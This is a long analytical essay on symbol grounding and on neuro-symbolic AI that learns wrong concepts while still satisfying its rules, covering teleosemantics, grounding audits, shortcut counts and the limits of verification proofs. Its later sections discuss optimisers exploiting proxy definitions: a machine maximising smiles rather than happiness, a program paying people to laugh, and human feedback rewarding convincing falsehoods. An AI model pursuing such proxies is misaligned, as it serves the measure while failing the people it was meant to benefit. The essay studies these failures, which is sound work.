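Fred Dretske and Ruth Millikan appealed to history instead. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but animals have hearts because pumping kept their ancestors alive. Pumping is therefore the heart's function, and a heart that stops pumping has gone wrong even if it still makes a noise. Dretske and Millikan applied this idea to representation; Dretske emphasised learning and Millikan emphasised natural selection. If learning or selection kept a detector because it responded to horses, its function is to indicate horses, and it fails when it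 fires at a cow.

On this account, a detector can represent something even if it is wrong most of the time. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that prey animals may often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. Suppose an animal takes fright a hundred times a year and a predator is present on five of those occasions. Its alarm still represents predators, because occasions like those five explain why the species has an alarm.

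History doesn't always pick out one meaning. Frogs snap at small, dark, moving things, and their ancestors survived because those things were usually flies. Selection could have favoured a detector for flies, for food, or for small, dark, moving things. On Millikan's approach, the signal means food, because that is what the frog's digestion needs from it. Other philosophers who accept a historical account think it means small, dark, moving things.

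Trained programs have the same difficulty. Stuart Armstrong's post *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically* imagines a neural network trained on pictures of black cats and white dogs. Its designer may think it classifies animals when it classifies colours. Both descriptions fit every correct answer during training, so we can't tell from the training history which is right. A picture of a black dog or a white cat would have shown which was right. The same applies to HORSE. If training included cows at dusk and penalised the detector for firing at them, firing at one now is an error by the standard used in training. If training never included such cows, the best reason for calling it an error is that the designer didn't want it, and the meaning of HORSE is then borrowed from the designer's wishes.

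### Language models and inherited grounding

A language model trained only on text has never encountered a horse. It calculates with vectors (long lists of numbers), but Coelho Mollo and Millière think it faces much the same problem as a system of symbols. They argue that at least some models can solve it, because a suitable causal connection and history could make their internal states refer to the world.

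One thought experiment is meant to show that sensory data would not be enough to connect a symbol to the world. In it, brain implants record everything that millions of people perceive and do over their lifetimes, and a network learns to predict the recordings. Its representation of "football" would be tied to the sight of a pitch and the feel of a kick. Yet the network would still have only recordings of other people's experience of footballs, much as a language model has only what people have written about them.

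In their view, the causal connection can run through people. Horses affect people, people write about horses, and their writing shapes the model. Many human connections to things are also indirect. Hardly anybody has been near enriched uranium, but people can refer to it because they learned the term from others, in a chain that leads back to someone who has been near it.

The required history is harder to supply, because a language model first learns to predict the next piece of a text, and its predictions are checked only against text. Developers then commonly train it on human feedback. People rank several answers to the same question, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and the developers adjust the language model to produce answers that the second model predicts people will rank highly. Since truthfulness is one thing the raters look for, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue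 that the model acquires the function of producing true statements, so a false statement is a failure by the model's own standard. They think examples in a prompt can temporarily set a similar standard. For instance, after researchers gave GPT-3 some colour names with their numerical colour codes, it did well on names outside the examples. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not intend any of this to show that a model understands anything.

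Human feedback rewards answers that seem true to raters, so a false answer gets as much reward as a true one if no rater would notice the error. This brings back Fodor's problem, with "true or convincingly false" in place of "horse or dim cow". The argument would be stronger for models trained against the facts themselves, for example by running a program the model has written and checking what it does.

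In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue that language models circumvent the symbol grounding problem rather than solve it, by working on text written by people who had already connected their words to the world. They compare how a person and a model get from a question to a claim. A person can read and interpret texts, and can also observe the world directly. A model turns a prompt into tokens, which a person then interprets, with no step in which the model observes the world.

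The comparison gives them a definition of failure. Let P_human(h) be the set of claims that an ideally informed person could draw from reliable texts in situation h, and P_AI(h) the set of claims that a reader gets from the model's answer. The answer is sound if

P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h),

which means that it adds no claim the texts don't support. Air Canada's chatbot failed when it told a passenger that he could claim a refund after his flight, which the airline's policy did not allow. By the same definition, a shopping company's support chatbot fails if it gives correct advice on programming, because the company's documents don't cover programming. A false claim can count as sound if the reliable texts contain it. So the definition measures whether a model stays within its sources, which is a reasonable thing to want from one that has nothing else to go on.

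Floridi and colleagues apply their conclusion to cameras and robots too. They discuss a 2025 experiment in which Wu and colleagues tested whether models link words to matching cues from a scene. Wu's team found parts of the network that carried information from the scene to the point where the model predicted the word, and disabling some of those parts made the predictions worse. Floridi and colleagues reply that the model was still matching one representation with another, since an image file is also a representation.

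This reply may apply to people as well as robots, since eyes also turn light into signals and a brain receives nothing else from them. If processing signals rules out a robot, something else has to explain why it doesn't rule out people. Floridi and colleagues mention bodily experience and membership of a community whose members must justify their claims. Appealing to experience leads back to Müller's hard problem. Community membership is a more practical criterion, since a passenger given a wrong answer about refunds can hold the airline responsible but not the chatbot.

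Much of the dispute is about whether inherited grounding counts as grounding. Harnad's "zebra" also inherits its grounding, but from detectors in the same system, which can examine new striped animals. A text-only model depends on observations made by others.

### Tracking across environments

In *Bridging syntax and semantics, empirically*, Armstrong asks in which environments a symbol is grounded, rather than simply whether it is. He counts a variable inside an agent as a symbol for a quantity in a given set of environments if knowing the variable allows one to predict the quantity well there. He includes the environments because people who disagree about grounding tend to have different ones in mind, with one person describing a case where the symbol works and the other a case where it doesn't.

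He suggests mutual information as a measure:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

H(Y) is the uncertainty about the quantity Y, measured in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty left once one knows the variable X. Suppose half the animals passing the horse detector are horses and half are cows, so there is one bit of uncertainty about each animal. In daylight the detector fires at every horse and no cows. This removes all the uncertainty, so HORSE scores 1 bit. At dusk the detector also fires at half the cows. It then fires at three of every four animals, and two of those three are horses. About 0.69 bits of uncertainty remain, so the score drops to 0.31. If the detector fires at every animal after dark, the score is zero.

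Armstrong's own example compares three ways of measuring temperature as conditions get harder:

| Environments | Thermostat | Person with a thermometer | Ideal superintelligent robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A laboratory | Tracks temperature | Tracks temperature | Tracks temperature |
| Ordinary life | Can fail if its thermometer is in the sun or somebody swaps a wire | Tracks temperature, and can move the thermometer into the shade | Tracks temperature |
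| A clumsy trickster interferes | Fails | Mostly protects the reading | Protects the reading |
| A very intelligent trickster interferes | Fails | Fails | Sees through the tricks |
| Every possible environment | Fails | Fails | Fails in some of them |

Outside the laboratory, the thermostat's variable predicts the current in its wire much better than it predicts the temperature, so Armstrong says it really measures current. By the same reasoning, HORSE measures "horse or dim cow". Tracking therefore doesn't solve Fodor's problem, but a designer who has already decided what a symbol should stand for can use it to measure how well the symbol does so and where it stops. The designer also has to check whether the symbol fires for the intended category or for the other one, because a detector that fired at every cow and no horses would also score a full bit.

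Some quantities become ill-defined before the symbols that track them fail. Temperature has an exact definition that holds almost anywhere. "Good person" is a coherent concept for beings much like present-day humans, and Armstrong thinks it could be extended to other kinds of agent in several ways. Happiness is probably closer to "good person" than to temperature. Before blaming a system for losing track of happiness in a very strange situation, one would have to check that people could agree on who was happy there.

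### Auditing the HAPPY program

*On Measuring Grounding and Generalizing Grounding Problems* (Quigley and Maynard, 2026) also treats grounding as a matter of degree, but scores it on five criteria. The evaluator first states the setting, the kind of meaning involved, the disturbances the system should withstand, and the range of cases that count. One of the paper's examples is a machine in a kitchen that hears "Pick up the red mug to the left of the bowl".

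- **Authenticity:** The mechanisms that connect the words to the kitchen operate inside the machine. In a stronger form, the machine also acquired them through its own learning or evolution.
- **Preservation:** "Red", "mug" and "bowl" each keep their intended meanings as the machine processes them.
- **Faithfulness:** The machine interprets the whole command as the speaker intended, and does so through mechanisms that it acquired because they led to success.
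- **Robustness:** A small disturbance, such as dimmer light or a misheard word, changes the interpretation only slightly.
- **Compositionality:** The machine builds the meaning of a phrase from its parts, so it can also cope with "the red mug behind the bowl".

The second half of faithfulness includes a causal test. The evaluator switches a mechanism M off and measures how much the success rate falls:

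effect of M = P(success with M on) − P(success with M off), averaged over the cases.

If the machine picks up the right mug in 90% of kitchens with its colour detector working and in 50% without it, the detector's effect on success is 0.4. The evaluator must also show that training produced the detector because it improved success. A lookup table that somebody typed in could have the same effect, but it would not meet this second requirement, because training did not produce it.

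The symbols in a hand-written knowledge base preserve meaning perfectly if the designer's stipulations are the standard. They also combine perfectly as long as every word is in the vocabulary, but most of these systems could not handle "quantum bachelor". The systems are also brittle, since a single wrong letter turns "cat" into "car". Quigley and Maynard accept that such systems can have the weak form of authenticity, but not the strong form unless they acquired their rules by learning or evolution.

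The same audit applies to two versions of the HAPPY program, with real people's happiness as the standard. One has no sensors, and the other has learned from examples to detect smiles and laughter reliably.

| Criterion | No sensors | Learned detectors, hand-written rule |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | Weak at most. The program runs its own rule, but a programmer wrote it, and nothing inside connects it to people. | Strong for SMILES and LAUGHS. Weak for HAPPY, because a programmer wrote the rule. |
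| Preservation | Fails. The symbols have their intended meanings only in the programmer's notes. | Holds for SMILES and LAUGHS. Fails for HAPPY. |
| Faithfulness: match | Fails. Invented tokens count as happy people. | Fails. An actor in a comedy counts, and a contented reader doesn't. |
| Faithfulness: history | Fails. Nothing in the program exists because it succeeded at finding happy people. | Holds for the detectors, which succeeded at finding smiles and laughter. Fails for the rule. |
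| Robustness | Fails. Typing SMILE for SMILES blocks the conclusion. | Depends on the detectors. HAPPY needs both, so it is more fragile than either. |
| Compositionality | Holds within the rule. | Holds within the rule. |

If the smile and laughter detectors each catch 95% of the cases they should, and their misses are independent, the program recognises about 90% of the people who are both smiling and laughing. If poor light cuts each detector's rate to 80%, the program recognises only 64% of them.

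The program meets the compositionality criterion because it combines the two symbols exactly as the rule requires, even though the resulting concept is wrong. A learned rule would do better on the history criterion, though learning can also produce the wrong concepts.

History should probably count for less than the other criteria in deciding whether to use a system, because a hand-built detector that works in every relevant case is as useful as a learned one that does. But nobody can test every case, and how a detector came about is some evidence of how it will behave in the untested ones.

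### How much grounding a task needs

A program that answers a person's questions may not need intrinsic meaning, because the person can interpret its symbols. Harnad said that grounding was a problem for modelling the mind, and that a program such as an automated dictionary did not need intrinsic meaning. The dictionary's reader knows what the words refer to, just as a physician using MYCIN knew what its symbols referred to in the patient.

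This works only if the person can notice a bad answer. The passenger who asked Air Canada's chatbot about refunds knew what a refund was but didn't know the policy. He needed either an answer that reliably tracked the policy without his help or a way to check it. A program that answers questions therefore needs to track its subject across the questions people actually ask, to the extent that they can't check the answers themselves.

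A system that acts alone needs better grounding than one whose symbols people can correct before it acts. How much better depends on what the system can do. Thermostats with mediocre grounding have controlled heating for decades without much trouble, because they can only switch a furnace on and off, and doing so rarely makes the thermometer misread the room's temperature. The HAPPY program can change what laughter indicates by paying people to laugh. Good test scores are not enough for a system like this. Its symbols must also track their referents in the environments that its actions can bring about and in those that other people might arrange to fool it.

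None of the systems in Armstrong's table tracks temperature in every possible environment, so requiring complete grounding would rule out people too. It is more reasonable to let a system act alone only in environments where someone has good evidence that its symbols work.

### A forecast about ungrounded models

In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Stuart Armstrong (2020) expected language models without grounding to stall near human ability, because he thought they would need it to go beyond what people have already written.

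Results from 2026 don't show a ceiling of this kind, at least in planning. Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched a leading specialised planner on Corrêa and colleagues' problems, whether or not the problems used familiar names. Few people could have solved the largest of these problems unaided.

Armstrong could fairly answer that his forecast was about ungrounded models, and that Gemini 3.1 Pro isn't a clear example of one. It learned from images as well as text, and developers now commonly train models on human feedback and on problems whose answers a computer can check. Some of this training supplies grounding on Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, but not on Floridi and colleagues'. Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore harder to explain for anyone who accepts the latter account and also expects ungrounded models to stall.

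Planning problems also state all their rules in symbols. A model doesn't need to know what a block looks like to find a valid sequence of moves, and a program can check the sequence without any real blocks. A high score therefore doesn't show how well the model would do on questions that people can settle only by looking.

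## Rules satisfied with the wrong concepts

Stevan Harnad's imagined network learned the word "horse" from somebody who corrected it whenever it used the wrong name. Naming everything in every training picture is expensive, so the designers of many recent systems, called neuro-symbolic, write rules by hand, let a neural network learn what the symbols in the rules stand for, and correct only the system's final decision. Researchers have generally expected the rules to push each symbol towards its intended meaning, much as Patrick Hayes expected a dense web of facts to do.

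A reasoning shortcut occurs when a system learns the wrong concepts but still satisfies the rules and makes the right decisions.

### Training on decisions alone

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, use the example of a car that must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light. A neural network, the concept extractor, takes a dashcam picture and gives a probability for each concept. A second component applies the rule. Suppose the picture shows a red light and an empty road, and the extractor gives 0.9 for RED-LIGHT and 0.2 for PEDESTRIAN. The car may go only if neither is present, which has a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, so the probability of stopping is 0.92. In general,

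P(decision | picture) = the sum of P(concepts | picture) over every combination of concepts that leads to that decision.

Training adjusts the extractor to make the correct decision more probable. But an extractor that misread the picture, giving 0.2 for RED-LIGHT and 0.9 for PEDESTRIAN, would also produce 0.92 and so get the same training score.

An extractor might also report a red light whenever there is a red light or a pedestrian. Its RED-LIGHT symbol then has the same fault as a HORSE symbol that also responds to cows at dusk. The car stops for pedestrians, as it should, but only because the extractor reports a red light. If engineers reuse the extractor in an ambulance that is allowed to ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance will not stop for pedestrians during one.

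This is a grounding failure because the rule is right but RED-LIGHT doesn't track red lights. A specification failure in training caused it. The designers wanted correct concepts but scored the extractor on correct decisions. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) calls correct decisions a proxy for the true concepts.

### Counting the unintended readings

A reading here is a mapping from what is in the picture to what the extractor reports. The number of readings that keep every decision right can be worked out by hand:

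1. There are four possible situations: neither concept is present, only a red light, only a pedestrian, or both. The extractor could give any of four reports in each, so there are 4⁴ = 256 readings.
2. When neither is present, the car should go. Only the report "neither" leads to that decision, so there is one choice.
3. In each of the other situations the car should stop. Three reports lead to stopping, so there are three choices each time.
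4. In total, 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 readings keep every decision right. One of them is correct, and the other 26 are reasoning shortcuts.

The rule in the HAPPY program, which joins SMILES and LAUGHS with "and", also allows 27 readings.

Suppose the designers add a second task. In an emergency, which the driver signals with a switch, the car goes exactly when there is no pedestrian. The same extractor has to serve both tasks.

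| What is in the picture | Reports that satisfy the first rule | Reports that satisfy both rules |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | neither | neither |
| Red light only | red light, pedestrian, or both | red light |
| Pedestrian only | red light, pedestrian, or both | pedestrian, or both |
| Both | red light, pedestrian, or both | pedestrian, or both |
| **Number of readings** | 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 | 1 × 1 × 2 × 2 = 4 |

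The three remaining shortcuts all detect pedestrians correctly. They can be wrong about the light only when a pedestrian is present, and in that case neither task depends on the light.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, proved a general formula for this count. Write g for the true concepts, α for a reading and β for the rules. In its current form, the theorem is:

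number of shortcuts = (number of readings α with β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data) − 1

The formula subtracts 1 to exclude the correct reading, which the 2023 version counted. It gives 26 shortcuts for the first task. Training on several tasks has the same effect as joining their rules with "and", so the formula gives 3 shortcuts for the two tasks together.

The theorem assumes that the correct decision depends on the picture only through the concepts, that each picture has one correct set of concepts, and that the rules give one decision for each set. The figure of 27 also requires that all four situations occur in training and that the extractor is flexible enough to learn any reading. If no training picture showed a pedestrian and a red light together, the extractor could report any set of concepts for that situation, and the number of readings would rise to 36.

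The word "exactly" in the emergency rule matters too. The ambulance rule in Marconato and colleagues' example allows the vehicle to go if there is an emergency and no pedestrian, but it doesn't give a decision for an emergency with a pedestrian. The theorem therefore wouldn't apply to that rule alone.

### Swapping left and right

In a standard test, these systems learn to read pairs of handwritten digits from examples that give only their sum. A programmer might create ten symbols for the left digit and ten for the right. If the network sees both digits at once, it may use the "left" symbols for the right digit and the "right" symbols for the left, since 3 + 4 and 4 + 3 are both 7. Programmers can easily miss this, because in ordinary code a variable called LEFT holds whatever they assign to it.

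*Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, like those that made the seasons interchangeable in a small knowledge base. In digit addition, swapping the left and right digits is only one possible shortcut. If a network can learn any reading of a digit pair, the counting formula gives about 5 × 10⁷⁸ readings that keep every sum correct.

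Reading each digit separately with the same network prevents the swap, but the examples also have to cover enough pairs. Suppose there are only two examples, a 4 and a 5 with the sum 9, and a 3 and a 2 with the sum 5. The network could read the 4 as any digit from 0 to 9, as long as it reads the 5 as whatever makes the sum 9. That gives ten possibilities, and the second example gives six, so 60 combined readings fit. In one of them, the 4 is read as 3, the 5 as 6, the 3 as 1 and the 2 as 4. If the designers add an example of two 5s with the sum 10, and another of a 5 and a 3 with the sum 8, only the correct reading fits.

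### When more data helps

More examples helped with the digits because they added new combinations. In the driving example the count of 27 already assumes every combination, so millions of extra pictures wouldn't reduce it. Marconato and colleagues state the general result as a failure of identifiability, which means that the data can't single out the correct extractor. Let f* be the correct extractor. If the rules give the same decision for different concepts, and the extractor is unrestricted, there is another extractor f such that

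β(f(x)) = β(f*(x)) for every picture x, although f ≠ f*.

Both get a perfect score, even with unlimited, error-free training data. *Neuro-Symbolic Continual Learning* (2023) points out that the problem also affects systems that soften the rules into degrees of truth, because softening usually preserves the unintended solutions along with the correct one.

A theorem by Yang and colleagues concerns the size of the possible error. It uses a quantity called knowledge complexity, the average number of concept combinations that a training decision rules out. In the driving example, "go" rules out three of the four combinations and "stop" rules out one. If half the training pictures call for stopping, the average is 2. The highest possible value is 3, one less than the number of combinations, and would mean that every decision left just one combination. Whenever knowledge complexity is below its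 maximum, extractors exist with

decision error = 0 and concept error → ∞.

Concept error can be infinite partly because it is measured as the negative logarithm of the probability that the extractor gives to the true concepts, which grows without limit as the extractor becomes more certain of a wrong answer. The theorem also proves only that such extractors exist, and training might rarely produce one. But it does mean that getting every decision right does not, by itself, limit how wrong the concepts can be.

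Wang and colleagues found conditions under which good decisions do lead to good concepts. The input must divide into k parts that the same network reads separately, and the rules must distinguish k copies of one value from k copies of another. Addition passes, because two 3s make 6 and two 7s make 14. A rule that asks whether two binary digits differ fails. The answer is "no" for two 0s and for two 1s, so a network can read every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 without making a mistake. If the conditions hold, then as the decision error approaches zero,

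concept error ≤ a constant × (decision error)^(1/k).

The exponent accounts for rules under which an isolated mistake doesn't change the decision. Suppose a network misreads a certain value one time in ten, and the decision is wrong only when it misreads both parts of a pair in the same way. If the parts vary independently, this happens once in a hundred pairs of that value. A concept error of 10% can therefore produce a decision error of only 1%. The number of examples that guarantees a given concept error also grows quickly with k. For pairs, halving the guaranteed error takes a little over four times as many examples.

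The driving rule distinguishes two yeses from two noes, but pedestrians and traffic lights are different kinds of thing and appear in the same picture. A more general result covers cases like this. If additional constraints reduce the number of shortcuts to zero, a perfect score on decisions guarantees correct concepts, as long as the component that applies the rules can't gain certainty by mixing concepts that lead to different decisions. The probabilistic calculation for the car meets this condition.

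### Decision scores and concept scores

In 2023, Marconato and colleagues measured how often training leads to shortcuts. They tested three neuro-symbolic systems on two small tasks, adding two handwritten digits and deciding whether the number of 1s among three binary digits is odd. The training data covered every combination. For each system and task, they collected 30 models with nearly perfect decisions, and between 83% and 100% of these had learned a shortcut. When they made the networks read each digit separately, none of them learned a shortcut.

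Reading the digits separately was not enough when the data had gaps. In another test, the systems saw only 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, each with two even digits or two odd ones. This let them exchange the meanings of even and odd digits while keeping the sums right. Their F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and penalise both missed cases and false alarms, were between 85 and 99 for the sums and below 1 for the digits.

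The researchers also used BDD-OIA, a collection of real dashcam pictures. A system has to use 21 yes-or-no concepts to choose among moving forward, stopping, turning left and turning right. They tested DeepProbLog, which joins neural networks to a probabilistic logic program. The table also includes its results on three digit pairs.

| Task and training for DeepProbLog | Decision score | Concept score |
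|---|---|---|
| Digits, sums only | 68.1 | 0.0 |
| Digits, products only | 100.0 | 37.6 |
| Digits, sums and products | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Driving, decisions only | 71.4 | 39.4 |
| Driving, with a reward for varied concepts | 72.1 | 48.1 |
| Driving, with labelled concepts | 68.2 | 60.5 |

On the sums alone, another of the systems scored 99.5 for its answers and 0.0 for the digits.

On the driving task, DeepProbLog scored only about 60 on the concepts even when they were labelled, so some concepts must be hard to recognise, and the labels for left turns were poor. The 39.4 is therefore better compared with 60 than with 100. The gap of 21 points is still large, and it doesn't seem to come only from unclear images, since for some decisions the network reported the same combination of concepts for every scene. Labelling the concepts also lowered the decision score by about three points, so a developer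 who chose a model by its decisions would have picked the one with much worse concepts.

Ordinary tests miss the problem because their pictures resemble the training pictures. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced rsbench, a set of arithmetic, logic and driving tasks with known shortcuts. For most tasks it can generate test pictures with combinations that were missing from training. In its two driving tasks, the rules allow shortcuts even if the training data cover everything. Bortolotti and colleagues tried several kinds of network, including some without hand-written rules, and called learning good concepts a "far-from-solved problem".

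The suite includes a program, countrss, that estimates the number of shortcuts before anyone trains a model. It assumes that the network processes each concept separately, so its estimate can be too low for a network that processes the whole picture.

A shortcut may never cause trouble if nobody reuses the concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a game in which a program must reach a pickaxe and a gem, then a door, while avoiding lava. The rewards don't distinguish the pickaxe from the gem, so the program may swap the two symbols. The swap doesn't affect how well it plays this game, but in a new task that needed only the gem, it could go to the pickaxe instead.

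### What the remedies cost

The next table shows several remedies applied to the first driving rule, assuming that training covers all four situations. The counts follow from the formula above.

| Remedy | Readings left | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27 | |
| Label pedestrians in every picture | 4 | People have to label the pictures. |
| Label pedestrians and red lights | 1 | The labelling takes about twice as much work. |
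| Add the emergency task | 4 | Somebody has to supply correct decisions for emergencies. |
| Require a second network to redraw the picture from the concepts | 6 | Redrawing a real street scene is very hard. |
| Give each concept its own detector and its own part of the picture | 1 | Something has to find the right part first. |
| Train several extractors and report where they disagree | 27 | This warns about shortcuts but doesn't remove them. |

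**Labelling concepts.** Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about two million combinations, although many can't occur. In the worst case, people would have to label every combination that can, because a flexible network may fit the labelled ones and still get the others wrong. *Right for the Right Reasons* reduces the work by labelling a few examples of each concept and having the network classify new cases by their similarity to these. This assumes the network represents examples of the same concept in similar ways. On the BDD-OIA driving data, neither full labelling nor this method has removed every shortcut. Models trained on huge collections of pictures and captions could also supply labels, but they sometimes misidentify basic concepts.

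**Adding tasks.** The choice of tasks strongly affects how many wrong readings remain. In the earlier examples, a 4 with a 5 and a 3 with a 2, a system that must give the sum and say whether the first digit is larger can still read the 4 as a 3, the 5 as a 6, the 3 as a 4 and the 2 as a 1. Asking for the sum and the product instead leaves four readings, because swapping 4 with 5, or 3 with 2, changes neither answer. Marconato and colleagues recommend this pair of tasks and say that it leaves only the correct reading, which is not quite right for these two examples. Asking for the sum, the product and whether the first digit is larger would leave only the correct reading.

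The designers of the car could add a rule that a red light and a green light are never on together. The extractor then couldn't report a pedestrian beside a green light as a red light. A sufficiently flexible extractor could still report a pedestrian as a red light where there is no green light, though a network that has learned to recognise pedestrians in some pictures will probably recognise them in others. The rule for addition can't be changed in this way, because any change would make it a different operation. If the system also learns the rules, the problem gets worse, because wrong concepts can then combine with wrong rules to give the right decisions.

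Separating the network's parts works well for digits, which are easy to cut apart. In a street scene, somebody must draw a box around each object, or another program must find the objects and will sometimes get them wrong.

**Reporting uncertainty.** When several readings fit the training data equally well, the system should at least not be confident in any of them. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as spreading probability evenly over all the concept combinations that fit the data equally well.

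Many extractors can't split their probability evenly between two readings like "1, 0" and "0, 1", because they give each concept a separate probability and multiply. Suppose a picture shows a 1 and a 0, and the system has only learned whether two binary digits differ. It should give each of those readings a probability of one half. With separate probabilities, the closest it can get is a probability of one half that each digit is a 1. Multiplying then gives a quarter to "1, 1", which leads to the wrong decision. Training penalises that, so the extractor tends to assign high probability to one reading.

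A method called bears avoids this by training several extractors, usually five to ten, and rewarding them for interpreting the same input differently. If one outputs "pedestrian" and another "red light", their averaged prediction is uncertain about both, but it stays confident about the green light because they agree on it. People can then label only the uncertain concepts, which takes fewer labels than the usual ways of choosing what to label. Training several extractors multiplies the computation needed, but a newer method gets similar or better results with a single, more complex extractor.

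### Proofs about PEDESTRIAN

Engineers use formal verification to prove that a program has some property for every possible input, which no amount of testing can show. For a car, they might want to prove that it always stops when there is a pedestrian in the road. Nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, so Marconato and colleagues explain that verifiers of neuro-symbolic systems use a trained concept extractor for the definition, sometimes one from a third party. The proof then concerns the symbol:

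- **Proved:** for every picture, if the extractor reports PEDESTRIAN, the car stops.
- **Wanted:** for every picture, if it shows a pedestrian, the car stops.
- **Missing:** for every picture, if it shows a pedestrian, the extractor reports PEDESTRIAN.

Suppose the extractor reports every pedestrian as a red light and never reports PEDESTRIAN. The proved statement is still true, because no picture could make it false. The car also stops for pedestrians in ordinary driving because of the rule about red lights, so road tests would seem to confirm the proof. Engineers could also prove that the ambulance never drives on in an emergency while the extractor reports PEDESTRIAN. That proof would be valid, but the ambulance would still drive at people. Brian Cantwell Smith's point that a proof shows only consistency with a specification applies here even if the specification is exactly what everyone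 wants.

Proponents of verified safety specifications can reply that every proof has premises, and that a proof with a doubtful premise is still useful. The proof covers everything the car does after the extractor reports PEDESTRIAN, so engineers can concentrate their tests on the extractor. This is a good reply if whoever issues the proof also states the premise that the extractor recognizes pedestrians correctly. The claim that the car "provably stops for pedestrians" omits that premise.

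They could also try to establish that premise. The procedure in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* can certify that a set of rules allows only the intended reading. But the certificate covers only the training task, and the network might still learn that task imperfectly or be given pictures unlike those in training. Tests with labelled pictures can estimate how often it misses a pedestrian under the conditions tested. If it misses one in a thousand, the proof does not cover what the car does in that case.

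Another option is to keep learned concepts out of the specification. Engineers could require that the car never moves while its sensors detect a solid object within a certain distance ahead. Distance sensors make mistakes too, but people can check them against a tape measure. However, this requirement is further from what people want. A car that met it perfectly would wait behind a drifting plastic bag, and could still set off towards a child running into the road just beyond the limit.

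## Categories defined by a list of features

According to the ancient biographer Diogenes Laertius, Plato defined a human being as a featherless biped and was applauded for it. Diogenes the Cynic plucked a chicken, carried it into Plato's lecture room and announced that this was Plato's human. The phrase "with broad nails" was then added to the definition.

The plucked chicken had both of the listed features, two legs and no feathers, so more accurate perception would not have prevented the misclassification. From here on, this report assumes perfect detectors, so that any failure comes from what the list leaves out.

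The definition of a human as a featherless biped would rarely have misled an Athenian sorting passers-by, because nearly all the two-legged creatures he met were people or birds, and feathers tell the two apart. It failed when someone deliberately made a counterexample.

### Why everyday categories resist definition

A strict definition gives necessary and sufficient conditions, a set of features that every member of a category has and that nothing else has in combination. In *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), Ludwig Wittgenstein argued that many ordinary words have no such definition. His best-known example was "game". Chess has a winner and a loser, but a child throwing a ball against a wall has neither. Patience needs no opponent, and some games take skill while others take only luck. Wittgenstein compared this to family resemblance, where some members of a family share a nose and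 others a way of walking, but there is no feature they all share.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann argued in 1945 that a definition can fit every case so far and still leave new ones undecided, which he called open texture. He imagined a creature that looks and behaves like a cat, then grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. People have no rule for deciding whether it is still a cat, and they couldn't have prepared one for every strange thing that might happen. A list of features that is complete for the world its writer knows can therefore become incomplete when that world changes.

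In essays from 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky pictured each thing as a point in a space with one dimension for every property, such as height or body temperature. Similar things lie close together, and a word like "human" names a cluster of points. A definition helps people find the cluster. "Featherless biped" is good enough for somebody who lives among people and birds, because no other cluster fits it. A plucked chicken also fits the definition, but it lies far from the human cluster in almost every other dimension.

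Many definitions still work well. An even number is a whole number divisible by 2, and anything that meets this definition is even because being even means nothing more. Gold is the element with 79 protons in its nucleus. This one feature largely determines how the metal melts, conducts and reacts, so nobody can keep the protons and change those properties.

Legal definitions often succeed because they are hard to exploit. Setting adulthood at eighteen ignores maturity, but nobody can turn eighteen early. When people can easily change a listed feature, they often do. Britain once taxed houses by their number of windows, as a rough sign of the owner's wealth, and some owners bricked up their windows. Courts can also consider a rule's purpose when they face a case its drafters missed. A short list can therefore be safe if the listed features are hard to produce without the unlisted ones, or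 if someone with common sense applies it.

### What a search does to a list

Suppose a designer cares about ten yes-or-no features but writes down only four. The other six can vary freely, so 2⁶ = 64 of the 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible combinations match the list. Only one of those 64 has all ten features as the designer wanted them.

A classifier sorts things that occur naturally, and in such things the features usually occur together. Of 1,000 things that pass the list, perhaps 990 also have the other six features, so the classifier is right 99% of the time. The remaining ten cases are spread over the 63 unwanted profiles. Most of those profiles never occur, so a test on ordinary examples would give excellent results.

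An optimiser chooses among the outcomes it could bring about, regardless of how common they are. If each feature takes one unit of effort to produce, the profile that passes with the least effort has the four listed features and none of the other six. It takes 4 units, compared with 10 for the profile the designer wanted. The optimiser picks it every time, so the classifier's 99% figure doesn't predict what the optimiser will do.

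This assumes that the optimiser can produce each feature separately, which often isn't true. The easiest way to get something that clucks, scratches and lays eggs is to get a hen. Hiring a good comedian may be the easiest way to make a room laugh, and then even the HAPPY program, which counts smiles and laughter, would do some good. Whether a list works under optimisation depends on whether it is easier to produce the features with the real thing or without it. That depends on what the optimiser can do, so a list that works for a weak system can fail for one with more options.

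### Training machines on smiles

In 2001, Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed a way to make very intelligent machines care about people. Simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness rewarded them and unhappiness punished them. His proposal resembles the HAPPY program, but with learned detectors and a longer list of signs.

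Yudkowsky asked in a 2006 draft chapter whether a sufficiently powerful machine of this kind would fill the galaxy with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces. In his essay "Magical Categories" (2008), he argued that people underestimate how complicated their categories are because they sort examples without noticing how they do it. Just as pictures of black cats and white dogs leave open whether a network should sort by animal or by colour, photographs of happy people smiling leave open whether a machine should pursue smiles or happiness. People settle unusual cases by drawing on other things they care about, which the photographs don't contain.

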